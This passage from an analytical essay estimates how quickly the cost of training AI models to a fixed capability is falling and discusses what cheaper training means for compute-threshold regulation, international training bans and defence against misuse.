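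The data also start only in 2023. Roodman and Bye describe a five-year trend, but the part before 2023 is an extrapolation supported by outside research, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. The method assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest model, which few do.

### Removing competition and cheaper chips

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the technical gains from the rest. They combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks. They then fitted this equation for each benchmark:

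log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(p/(1 − p)) + β₂ × time

Here p is the model's score, and β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The main analysis uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The table shows the yearly fall in price, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, adjusted for hardware |
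|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4–11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2–9.6) | 3.2-fold (1.5–6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3–25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9–11.3) | 3.3-fold (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 4.7-fold (0.7–32) | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to remove the effect of competition. Any company can run an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Dividing out the improvement in hardware then leaves a fall of about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better data and distillation.

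Gundlach and colleagues make a slightly too large adjustment for hardware. They use Rahman's estimate that a dollar buys 30% more performance each year, which lowers the cost of a fixed amount of computation by 23%. But they treat it as a 30% fall in cost, so they divide by 1.43 instead of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 changes the two results to 3.5-fold and 3.6-fold.

A bigger doubt is whether open-weight prices stay close to cost. *Observations about LLM inference pricing* cites figures DeepSeek published about its own service. DeepSeek was among the cheapest sellers of its models, yet it reported theoretical revenue of $562,027 a day and a profit of 545% of cost. On those numbers, it could have cut its prices more than sixfold without any technical improvement and still covered its running costs. The real margin was smaller, because the calculation ignores discounts and prices all use at the more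 expensive model's rate. Even so, competition could also explain some of the fall in open-weight prices.

The choice of models matters at least as much. When Gundlach and colleagues include open-weight models that weren't the best value of their time, the price on GPQA Diamond falls only 1.2-fold a year before any hardware adjustment, and the uncertainty interval includes a price increase. They reasonably point out that developers build many models for other goals, such as speed. Still, the 3-fold rate describes the best-value models on two tests, not open models in general.

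They also find that prices fell fastest at high levels of capability. The price of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. But running whichever model was best at the time became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the leading models are larger and produce longer outputs. The cost of training them has also grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

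### Price per token and price per task

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline, using the kind of price index that statistical agencies use for computers. It estimates how price varies with capability across all the models on sale, then uses this to estimate how the price of a fixed level of capability changes. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price, measured per token, fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scores give declines of 1.4- to 2.4-fold a year.

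Almost none of this decline came from price cuts on existing models, whose prices fell only about 7% a year. Companies instead released better models at similar prices. The index fell in a few steps when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and didn't fall from January to July 2026.

Zhu measures the whole market, while Roodman follows the cheapest model at each level, but that difference can't fully explain the gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold. In Zhu's data, the lowest price among models above a fixed level of general capability falls only 1.6- or 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. The two studies also use different units. Zhu tracks the price per token, and Roodman tracks the price per answer at a given score, choosing the cheapest model and reasoning setting.

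The price per token can fall while the price of a completed task rises. If the price per token halves but a new reasoning model writes five times as many tokens, each task costs 2.5 times as much. Zhu first reported that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, then withdrew the result in a later version. The revised estimates range from a fall of 38% a year to a rise of 120%, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so the data can't show how token use changed.

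Longer answers can also raise the price of using a model even as training cost falls. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B took far less compute to train than Qwen2.5-72B but cost far more to run on the same tests.

### Smaller models trained on more text

Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to use. They train a smaller model than the compute-optimal one (the best for a fixed training budget) on far more text, as Meta did with Llama 3 70B. Researchers call this overtraining.

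Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens is compute-optimal. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and using the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with their exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens, gives how much text a smaller model would need to reach the same loss.

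| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute per token of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| 50 billion | 4.8 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| 25 billion | 23 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |

Halving the model's size halves the cost of use and adds only about 20% to the cost of training. The smallest model costs a quarter as much to use but 2.9 times as much to train. At $2 per chip-hour and a third of an H100's peak speed, the training cost rises from about $2 million to $5.8 million. If the seller passes on the saving, the price falls fourfold, and an analyst who assumed that training cost had fallen by the same factor would underestimate it by a factor of nearly 12.

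The smallest model repays its extra training after about 15 trillion tokens of use:

(3.45 × 10²⁴ − 1.2 × 10²⁴) / (2 × 10¹¹ − 5 × 10¹⁰) = 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens

At 1,000 tokens per answer, that is 15 billion answers. A developer who needs a capable model for only a few million answers would do better with the compute-optimal model, even though it looks expensive compared with the models on sale.

Overtraining can make up for only so much reduction in model size. By the same formula, a model about ten times smaller than the compute-optimal one could never match its loss, however much data it trained on, because the smaller model's size alone would add as much to the loss as the larger model's limits on size and data combined. The exact cost is also uncertain for the smallest model in the table, which trains on over 900 tokens per parameter, far above the compute-optimal ratio of about 20.

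### From a fall in price to a fall in training compute

Suppose that the compute needed to use a model of fixed capability falls 3-fold in a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, and that models write as many tokens per task as before. The newer model then has a third as many active parameters. What happens to training compute depends on how much text the developer used:

- If better methods allowed the smaller size and the developer kept 20 tokens per parameter, the training tokens also fell to a third, so training compute fell 9-fold.
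- If better methods allowed the smaller size but the developer used as much text as before, training compute fell 3-fold.
- If the methods were the same and the developer only trained a smaller model for longer, training compute rose about 1.8-fold.

The same fall in price is therefore consistent with training compute halving every 3.8 months, halving every 7.6 months, or not falling. In practice, developers combine these choices, and changes in margins and answer length add more uncertainty.

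Prices are still useful as a rough check. If the cheapest models at a given level of capability had stayed the same price for several years while chips improved, it would be hard to believe that developers had learned to train much smaller models to that level. Most measures that track the best-value models show prices falling several-fold a year, which makes large efficiency gains more plausible. The adjusted rate of about 3-fold is also close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for training, but the two studies measure different things, so this agreement adds little support. Calculating a halving time for training would require the parameter counts and training tokens of the models behind the low prices, and the leading closed developers no longer publish either.

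## When different kinds of builders could afford a past frontier model

When a builder can afford to match a past model depends on the model's original training cost, the builder's budget, and how fast costs fall each year. GPT-4's final training run in 2022 cost about $40 million. At the published rates of decline, a builder with $1 million would have had to wait between 1.4 and 5 years after GPT-4's release to match it.

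### Four budgets

The last column of the table assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour and a third of an H100's peak speed.

| Builder | Budget for one run | Compute it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $10,000 | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| University group | $100,000 | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Small company | $1 million | 6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Large company or state | $100 million | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Hobbyists usually spend far less than $10,000. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes volunteers who took turns training one small model, using a single GPU at a time, for about $180–260 in total.

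A budget of $100,000 is high for a university group. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. Most could use one to eight GPUs for days, or sometimes weeks, at a time, and 85% had no money for cloud computing. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 87.8% of the NLP researchers it surveyed had access to only 9.7% of the GPUs. Few researchers will need hundreds of GPUs for weeks, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation. But some projects, such as *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, do reach this scale. It took about 51,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $102,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

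Small companies have trained well-known models for about $1 million. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, puts the cost of training the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion at $600,000. It puts the full cost of developing a frontier model in early 2024 at around $100 million, which only large companies and states can afford.

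### The wait for GPT-4's level

If the cost of a fixed capability level falls by the same factor each year, the wait is

years = ln(starting cost / budget) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

For a budget of $1 million and a cost that falls 3.9-fold a year, the wait is ln(40)/ln(3.9), or 2.7 years. The next table uses three yearly rates for the fall in compute and multiplies each by 1.3 to account for cheaper hardware. The repeats of GPT-2 and the small experiments on data suggest a rate of about 1.6-fold, Ho and colleagues' statistical fit gives 3-fold, and Epoch AI guesses 10-fold in its newsletter. The waits start from GPT-4's release in March 2023 and are simple arithmetic, not published forecasts.

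| Budget | 2.1-fold a year (1.6 × 1.3) | 3.9-fold a year (3 × 1.3) | 13-fold a year (10 × 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| $1 million | 5.0 years (March 2028) | 2.7 years (late 2025) | 1.4 years (August 2024) |
| $100,000 | 8.2 years (May 2031) | 4.4 years (August 2027) | 2.3 years (July 2025) |
| $10,000 | 11.3 years (July 2034) | 6.1 years (April 2029) | 3.2 years (June 2026) |

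The starting cost affects the wait much less than the rate of decline does. Starting from the rental estimate of $78 million instead of Cottier and colleagues' $40 million adds 11 months to each wait at the slowest rate, six at the middle rate and three at the fastest.

Hardware has reduced renters' costs less than assumed in the table. Scharre's figures imply that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Repeating that run unchanged on H100s, at a third of their peak speed, would cost about $46 million at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour. That is only a 1.7-fold drop from $78 million, or about 1.2-fold a year.

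### Low-cost runs of 2025 and 2026

If the cost fell 13-fold a year, training a model of GPT-4's level from scratch should have cost about $10,000 by mid-2026. The table lists the most relevant runs with published or estimated costs.

| Model | Date | Cost of the run | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | $5.6 million | comparable to GPT-4o, according to DeepSeek |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | about $4.2 million | 90% on MMLU |
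| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | about $430,000 | 85% on MMLU |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2025 | about $719,000 | 82% on GSM8K |
| Puro-2B | August 2026 | $6,900 | 60% on GSM8K |
| CloverLM | 2026 | $5,600–10,000 | almost GPT-3 |

GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and 92% on GSM8K, the school-level maths test.

gpt-oss-20b is the cheapest of these models that comes close to GPT-4. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 2.1 million H100-hours for the larger model and "almost 10x fewer" for the smaller one. At $2 an hour, training the smaller model cost about $430,000. It scored 85.3% on MMLU, about one point below GPT-4. It also scored 91.7% without tools on the 2025 AIME maths competition, while GPT-4 scored 1% on a mock AIME.

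The match has limits. With little thinking, gpt-oss-20b's MMLU score drops to 80.4%, and the model averaged over 20,000 thinking tokens per AIME problem. OpenAI says the model's small size hurts its performance on tests that need more knowledge. The card lists the chip-hours under pre-training, so they may not include post-training. The card also doesn't state whether OpenAI used its stronger models as teachers.

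If one accepts that gpt-oss-20b matched GPT-4, the cost of training a model to that level fell 6.6-fold a year from an estimated $40 million, or 8.8-fold from an estimated $78 million. At the slowest rate, 2.1-fold a year, the $40 million would have fallen to $6.9 million by August 2025. Even gpt-oss-120b, which beat GPT-4 on MMLU by several points, cost less than that, so the slowest rate is too slow for a leading developer. At 3.9-fold a year, the cost would have fallen to $1.5 million. gpt-oss-20b cost less, and reached that lower cost almost a year sooner than the 3.9-fold rate implies.

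The 13-fold rate predicts a training cost of $86,000 for August 2025, a fifth of what gpt-oss-20b cost to train. This gap alone is weak evidence against the rate, because another developer may have trained a cheaper model without publishing its cost. For example, *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists neither training hours nor cost for Kimi K2, Qwen3 or GLM-4.5.

Better evidence comes from teams that tried to train the best model they could for under $10,000. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens for $6,900. They used RTX 5090 gaming chips, 8-bit arithmetic, a variant of the Muon optimiser and a training schedule that put the best text last. The model's performance came close to that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024.

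Puro-2B's training took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 had fallen 10-fold a year, half of Puro-2B's training compute would have been enough by August 2026, yet Puro-2B was far behind GPT-4 on school maths. The comparison is a little unfair to Puro-2B, because Luo and colleagues tested it before post-training. They also trained a very small model for a long time, which isn't the best use of a fixed budget. Neither point seems likely to explain so large a gap.

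*Speedrunning GPT3* describes CloverLM, a 4-billion-parameter model that came close to GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B on multiple-choice tests. Its main run took about 1,600 hours on Nvidia's B300 chip and cost between $5,600 and $10,000. Meta's run for OPT-175B cost $1.98 million in 2022, so the cost fell 200- to 350-fold in about four years, or 3.5- to 4-fold a year. Part of that drop was a one-time gain from training with 4-bit numbers.

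CloverLM also allows a rough check on the date when an individual could afford GPT-4's level. GPT-4 took about 60 times as much compute as GPT-3. If $10,000 buys GPT-3's level in 2026 and the cost falls 3.9-fold a year, the same sum will buy 60 times as much about three years later, in 2029. That agrees with the table. But GPT-4's developers also had better methods than GPT-3's, so the true gap between the models is more than 60-fold and the date should be later.

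*HRM-Text* (2026), which presents a new recurrent design, concludes that pre-training is now within reach of individuals. That is true of small models. But the documented runs rule out a 13-fold yearly fall in training costs for individuals using public methods, though not for a company with better methods or strong teacher models.

### The same calculation for Grok 4

For Grok 4, released in July 2025, the starting cost is Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million.

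| Budget | 2.1-fold a year | 3.9-fold a year | 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.2 years (2027) | 1.2 years (2026) | 0.6 years (2026) |
| $1 million | 8.5 years (2033) | 4.6 years (2030) | 2.4 years (2027) |
| $100,000 | 11.6 years (2037) | 6.2 years (2031) | 3.3 years (2028) |
| $10,000 | 14.7 years (2040) | 7.9 years (2033) | 4.2 years (2029) |

Cottier and colleagues give a range of 0.3 to 4 times their cost estimates. If the same range applies here, the dates that assume costs fall 3.9-fold a year could be up to 11 months earlier or a year later.

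A bigger problem is that Grok 4 probably used far more compute than it needed, since GPT-5 soon matched it with a fifth as much. If the starting cost is also cut to a fifth, or $98 million, the dates move 1.2 years earlier at the middle rate, and a builder with $100 million and OpenAI's methods wouldn't have had to wait at all.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the whole budget as money for one successful run, but builders also have to pay for experiments and failures. Doubling the cost to cover them, as suggested earlier for a follower, adds 11 months to the wait if the cost falls 2.1-fold a year, six months at 3.9-fold and three at 13-fold. Research projects can need much more than double. The largest single run in *LinMix* took 1,700 GPU-hours, but the reported experiments took 34,000 in total, and preliminary work and failed jobs brought that to 51,000.

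Staff costs affect a small company most. At the $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues assume for a researcher at a leading company, three people would use up nearly all of the $1 million. If half the budget instead goes to cheaper staff and a quarter to experiments, $250,000 is left for the final training run. With training costs falling 3.9-fold a year, the company then reaches GPT-4's level in late 2026 instead of late 2025. A university group usually pays its students from other funds, so staff costs delay it less.

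Free public filtered datasets are large enough for all but the largest of these budgets, but a builder who needs examples written by experts has to pay extra.

Better methods probably help small budgets less than large ones, because some innovations help mainly in large runs. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, says the cost of training GPT-2 falls 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, training a model to GPT-4's level would cost $10,000 in 2032, three years later than if the cost fell 3.9-fold a year. An individual's budget buys enough compute to train a model with about 7 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and a model that small can store few rare facts.

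Getting the chips can be harder than finding the money. Khandelwal and colleagues report that 41% of the academics they surveyed could not run a job across several machines. A group with $85,000 could buy a machine with four A100s. Running at a third of peak speed, it would take four and a half years to do the computation that $100,000 of rent buys. Renting is faster for a single run but more expensive for steady use. A machine with eight A100s costs less than $200,000 to own and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

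Puro-2B's low price also depended on its chips. Its cost works out to 31 cents per GPU-hour, with the computing provided by an investment firm. The same number of FLOP would cost about $28,000 on H100s rented at $2 an hour and running at a third of their peak 16-bit speed. Builders who rent from a large cloud company may pay several times the going rate. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses Amazon's price of $14.21 an hour for a B200, more than twice the price of $6.75 on Ornn in September 2026.

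A stall in hardware prices would matter most if the compute needed fell slowly. The wait until a builder could train a model at GPT-4's level on a $1 million budget would lengthen from 5.0 to 7.8 years if the compute needed fell 1.6-fold a year, from 2.7 to 3.4 years if it fell 3-fold, and from 1.4 to 1.6 years if it fell 10-fold.

Together, these corrections suggest that a capable small company will be able to afford to match GPT-4 around the end of 2026. A university group will probably have to wait until 2028 or later, and an individual until the early 2030s. These dates assume training from scratch, and fine-tuning a strong downloaded model costs far less.

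### Scharre's projections and the record

In March 2024, Scharre published a projection of this kind. It assumes that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years and that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability halves every 8.4 months. Together, these trends would cut the cost about 3.7-fold a year, close to the middle rate above.

| Model to match | Original cost | Projected cost of matching it |
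|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (dated to 2022) | $50 million | $4 million in 2024, $250,000 by 2026 |
| Frontier model of 2026 | $1.5 billion | $30 million by 2029, $2 million by 2031 |
| Frontier model of 2028 | $10 billion | $160 million in 2031, $10 million in 2033 |

The projection for 2024 held up well. DeepSeek-V3, released that December, cost $5.6 million to train and was probably better than the original GPT-4. For 2025, Scharre's rates imply a cost of just under $1 million, and gpt-oss-20b cost less than half that.

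The $250,000 projected for 2026 is harder to judge. Because chip rents have risen, repeating gpt-oss-20b's run would have cost about $590,000 in October 2026, more than when OpenAI released it. Lowering that to $250,000 at the same rent would mean cutting chip-hours by a factor of 2.4. A leading developer may well be able to do that, but none of the documented low-cost runs has done it.

Scharre's figure for the 2026 frontier looks too high. Poleg found tenfold growth since GPT-4, which had brought the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database to only about $400 million to $500 million by July 2026. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Larger, undisclosed runs may exist. If the real starting cost is a third of what Scharre assumed, the capability of a 2026 frontier model will become affordable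 about ten months earlier than projected.

Scharre also considers builders who can't buy new chips, such as Chinese companies under US export controls. If the controls worked perfectly, using older chips could make training about ten times as expensive by 2027. At the rate of progress Scharre uses, better algorithms alone would cut the cost tenfold in 2.3 years, so the report expects these builders to be two to three years behind the frontier. This estimate assumes that new methods remain public, but Scharre notes that leading companies had already begun to withhold theirs.

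Many builders may never have to wait until they can afford their own training run, because a richer builder may openly release an equivalent model first. Scharre counts 14 months from GPT-3 to an open equivalent, and seven months for GPT-3.5. As the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls, more organisations can afford it, so one of them is more likely to release its model openly.

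## What cheaper training means for rules and defences that assume few builders

Some rules for AI, and some plans for defending against its misuse, assume that only a few organisations can train a powerful model. As training gets cheaper, more organisations can reach any given level of capability, so the assumption stops being true for that level. But the richest developers also get more for their money, so they can stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues work out what these two effects mean for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a pathogen.

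If a capability appears only above some level of performance, the developers with the largest budgets reach it first, companies with moderate budgets later, and individuals last. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time before a dangerous capability spreads to malicious or careless builders. In this period, developers and governments can find out what the new models do and prepare for others to have them.

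### How long the critical period lasts

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run and finds that the model can break into well-defended networks. If the cost of matching it falls 3.9-fold a year, a company with $20 million could match it after 1.2 years and a group with $1 million after 3.4 years. The smaller group would wait 6.2 years if the cost fell 2.1-fold a year and 1.8 years if it fell 13-fold.

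Not all of that time is available for preparation. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, developers may not notice a dangerous capability until many people are using the model. If a developer takes six months to discover it and governments take another six months to act, 2.4 of the 3.4 years remain. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, or someone steals them, there may be no critical period.

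The leading developer also improves in the meantime. If it still spends $100 million on each run, its newest model will have 100 times as much effective compute as the group's, the same ratio as at the start. In practice, leading developers have raised their budgets and kept some of their methods secret, and both widen the gap.

More compute doesn't always bring a useful advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly mattered and smaller developers could catch up. If a dangerous capability has a similar ceiling, the leading developer's advantage will shrink even if it keeps outspending everyone else.

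### A fixed limit on training compute

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

The limit stays fixed while training methods improve. The table starts with a model that took exactly 10²⁵ FLOP to train and shows what matching it would take three years later. The costs are based on $2 per chip-hour and H100s running at a third of their peak speed.

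| Yearly fall in compute | Compute needed after three years | Share of the EU limit | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | a quarter | $4.1 million |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 1/27 | $620,000 |
| 10-fold | 10²² FLOP | 1/1,000 | $17,000 |

A developer who stays just under the limit gains by the same factor. If training efficiency improves 3-fold a year, after three years a run of almost 10²⁵ FLOP would do as well as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP did at the start, which is about half the compute used to train Grok 4. If it improves 10-fold a year, the same run would match one of 10²⁸ FLOP, or 20 times Grok 4's compute.

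Some of this has already happened. Training GPT-4 took about twice the EU's compute limit, while training gpt-oss-20b, which nearly matched it on MMLU, took about a thirtieth of the limit. But the 10-fold rate probably overstates how fast costs are falling for small builders, as Puro-2B's weak maths score suggests.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, thinks compute thresholds are a weak way to regulate AI. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She also points out that no model in use at the time met the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a US executive order, so the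 rule did nothing about the harms of existing models.

Developers can also add capability without a large training run, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, fine-tuning and longer thinking during use as ways to do so. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), extra thinking could let a model below a threshold match the capability of models above it. But a model as capable as GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times the usual compute per answer.

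### Moving the limit or adding tests

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. They defend it as a first filter because regulators can estimate it before training starts and cloud companies can check it without seeing the model. Developers also can't easily evade it, because with a given method, using less compute produces a weaker model. Models above the limit would then go through capability tests, which would determine what safeguards the developer needs.

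Such tests can free a harmless model from unnecessary duties, but they miss a dangerous one that is too small to trigger testing. The EU law partly covers this gap by letting the Commission classify a model as risky by other criteria, including its training data and number of users. However, the Commission still has to find out that the model exists and is worth examining.

Regulators could lower the limit as methods improve. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper bound on how fast regulators would need to lower it, since society may also get better at coping with models of a given capability. But lowering the EU limit 27-fold after three years would cover training runs that cost $620,000, which many small companies could afford. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed even the current limit of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.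 A fixed limit can therefore cover more models each year and still miss more of the capable ones.

Others would raise the limit. Heim and Koessler mention a rule that sets it at a tenth of the largest run so far, which would now be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest runs keep growing 5-fold a year, that limit will rise 125-fold in three years. A rising limit makes sense if the aim is to examine each new capability when it first appears. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, argues that new risks will probably appear first in the models with the most training compute. Innovations that work best at large scale strengthen that argument, because they help the biggest developers most and slow the spread of capabilities to small ones.

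Raising the limit does nothing to stop an old capability from spreading, but lowering it burdens ever smaller builders, so no single number can prevent both problems for long. The EU has not yet decided whether to raise or lower its limit. The Commission must by law update it when technical progress makes that necessary, and a review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that as of April the Commission had not committed to a change.

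### Much lower limits

Some researchers want governments to ban large training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four set a limit in FLOP above which training would be illegal, and the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a capability that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train would take 10²⁴ in 6.3 years. If it falls 10-fold a year, that would take three years.

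The strictest proposal comes from MIRI's governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At a third of peak speed, 16 H100s need about three weeks for 10²² FLOP and six years for 10²⁴, so a secret run above the 10²⁴ limit would be impractical.

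Training on the 16 chips would become practical if algorithms kept improving. After three years of 3-fold annual progress, 3.7 × 10²² FLOP would train a model as capable as 10²⁴ FLOP does today, and the 16 chips could finish in under three months. To keep the same level of control, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year. By the third year they would have to monitor every H100, and home computers would eventually become a concern.

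Scher and colleagues would let governments change the limits, but they don't think limits are enough. They would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable or easier to train in secret. This ban would restrict what scientists may study, whereas most laws on dangerous technology restrict equipment or materials.

Enforcing the agreement would be highly intrusive. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips, partly by monitoring electricity use. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to data centres, and officials would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the banned research. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but expect uncontrolled development to concentrate power even more. They also acknowledge that there is no political will for such an agreement yet.

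### Surveillance or better defences

If control over chips eventually fails, a society could watch the people who might misuse AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for preparing to do this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though it concerns dangerous technology in general. He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Threats of punishment wouldn't be enough, because a few people would use such a bomb even if it meant their own death.

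Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon if they could. At a rate of one in a million, if 10,000 people typical of the population could build one, the expected number of attackers would be 0.01. With 100 million people, it would be 100. Governments could prevent the attacks only by watching everyone closely enough to notice the preparations. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers review what it flags. This system would take years to build, so governments that wait for a clear threat might start too late.

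Bostrom doesn't claim that such a technology is certain to appear, and he gives no overall verdict on surveillance, which could help despots and suppress unpopular opinions. His argument applies to AI only if training becomes so cheap that individuals can do it on hardware nobody can monitor. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train when it first appears. One H100 running at a third of its peak speed does about 10²² FLOP in a year, so the compute needed would have to fall about 10,000-fold before one chip could train the model in that time. This would take about 20 years if the requirement fell 1.6-fold a year, eight years at 3-fold and four at 10-fold, or somewhat less if chips get faster. Until then, monitoring data centres could be enough.

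The argument also holds only if attackers keep their advantage after defenders have had those years to prepare. Pilz and colleagues think that in some fields they won't. A leading developer could use its newest model to find weaknesses in software before older or smaller models can exploit them. It also has far more chips, so it can run many more copies of its model. This works only if the critical period is longer than the time it takes to find and fix the weaknesses. In the earlier example, a hospital that takes four years to replace its software would be exposed to the group with $1 million.

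Using AI for defence may itself be intrusive. AI that protects a network may need access to sensitive systems and permission to act without human approval, and protecting people from AI manipulation could mean reading private messages. The leading model also has to be controllable, or using it for defence creates another danger.

Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be catastrophic and too hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually succeeds, they expect a period in which attackers have capable models and defenders haven't yet caught up.

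The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs between fields. In software, once someone has fixed a program, every user can easily install the fix, so a lead of a few years is valuable. Biology looks worse for defenders. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable model of proteins could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one, so a large lead in compute might not help defenders much.

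### Being able to train a model and being able to do harm

The number of people who can afford to train a dangerous model is a poor guide to the number who can do harm with one. Someone who wants to release a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Cheaper training doesn't directly weaken such controls, although a more capable model might help someone get around them.

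These controls would also cover specialised models, which limits on compute tend to miss. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. That is a hundredth of the level at which MIRI's proposal would require approval. Similar tools could help someone design a weapon.

Cheaper training therefore adds most to the danger when an attacker lacks only the model and nobody has released an equivalent. Cyberattacks fit that description best, since they need little besides a model and the chips to run it, but they are also where a defender's lead helps most. In biology, a lead helps less, but the attacker still has to get the materials and make them work. The case for watching everyone is strongest for a technology where having the model is enough to cause a catastrophe and a better model can't prevent it.
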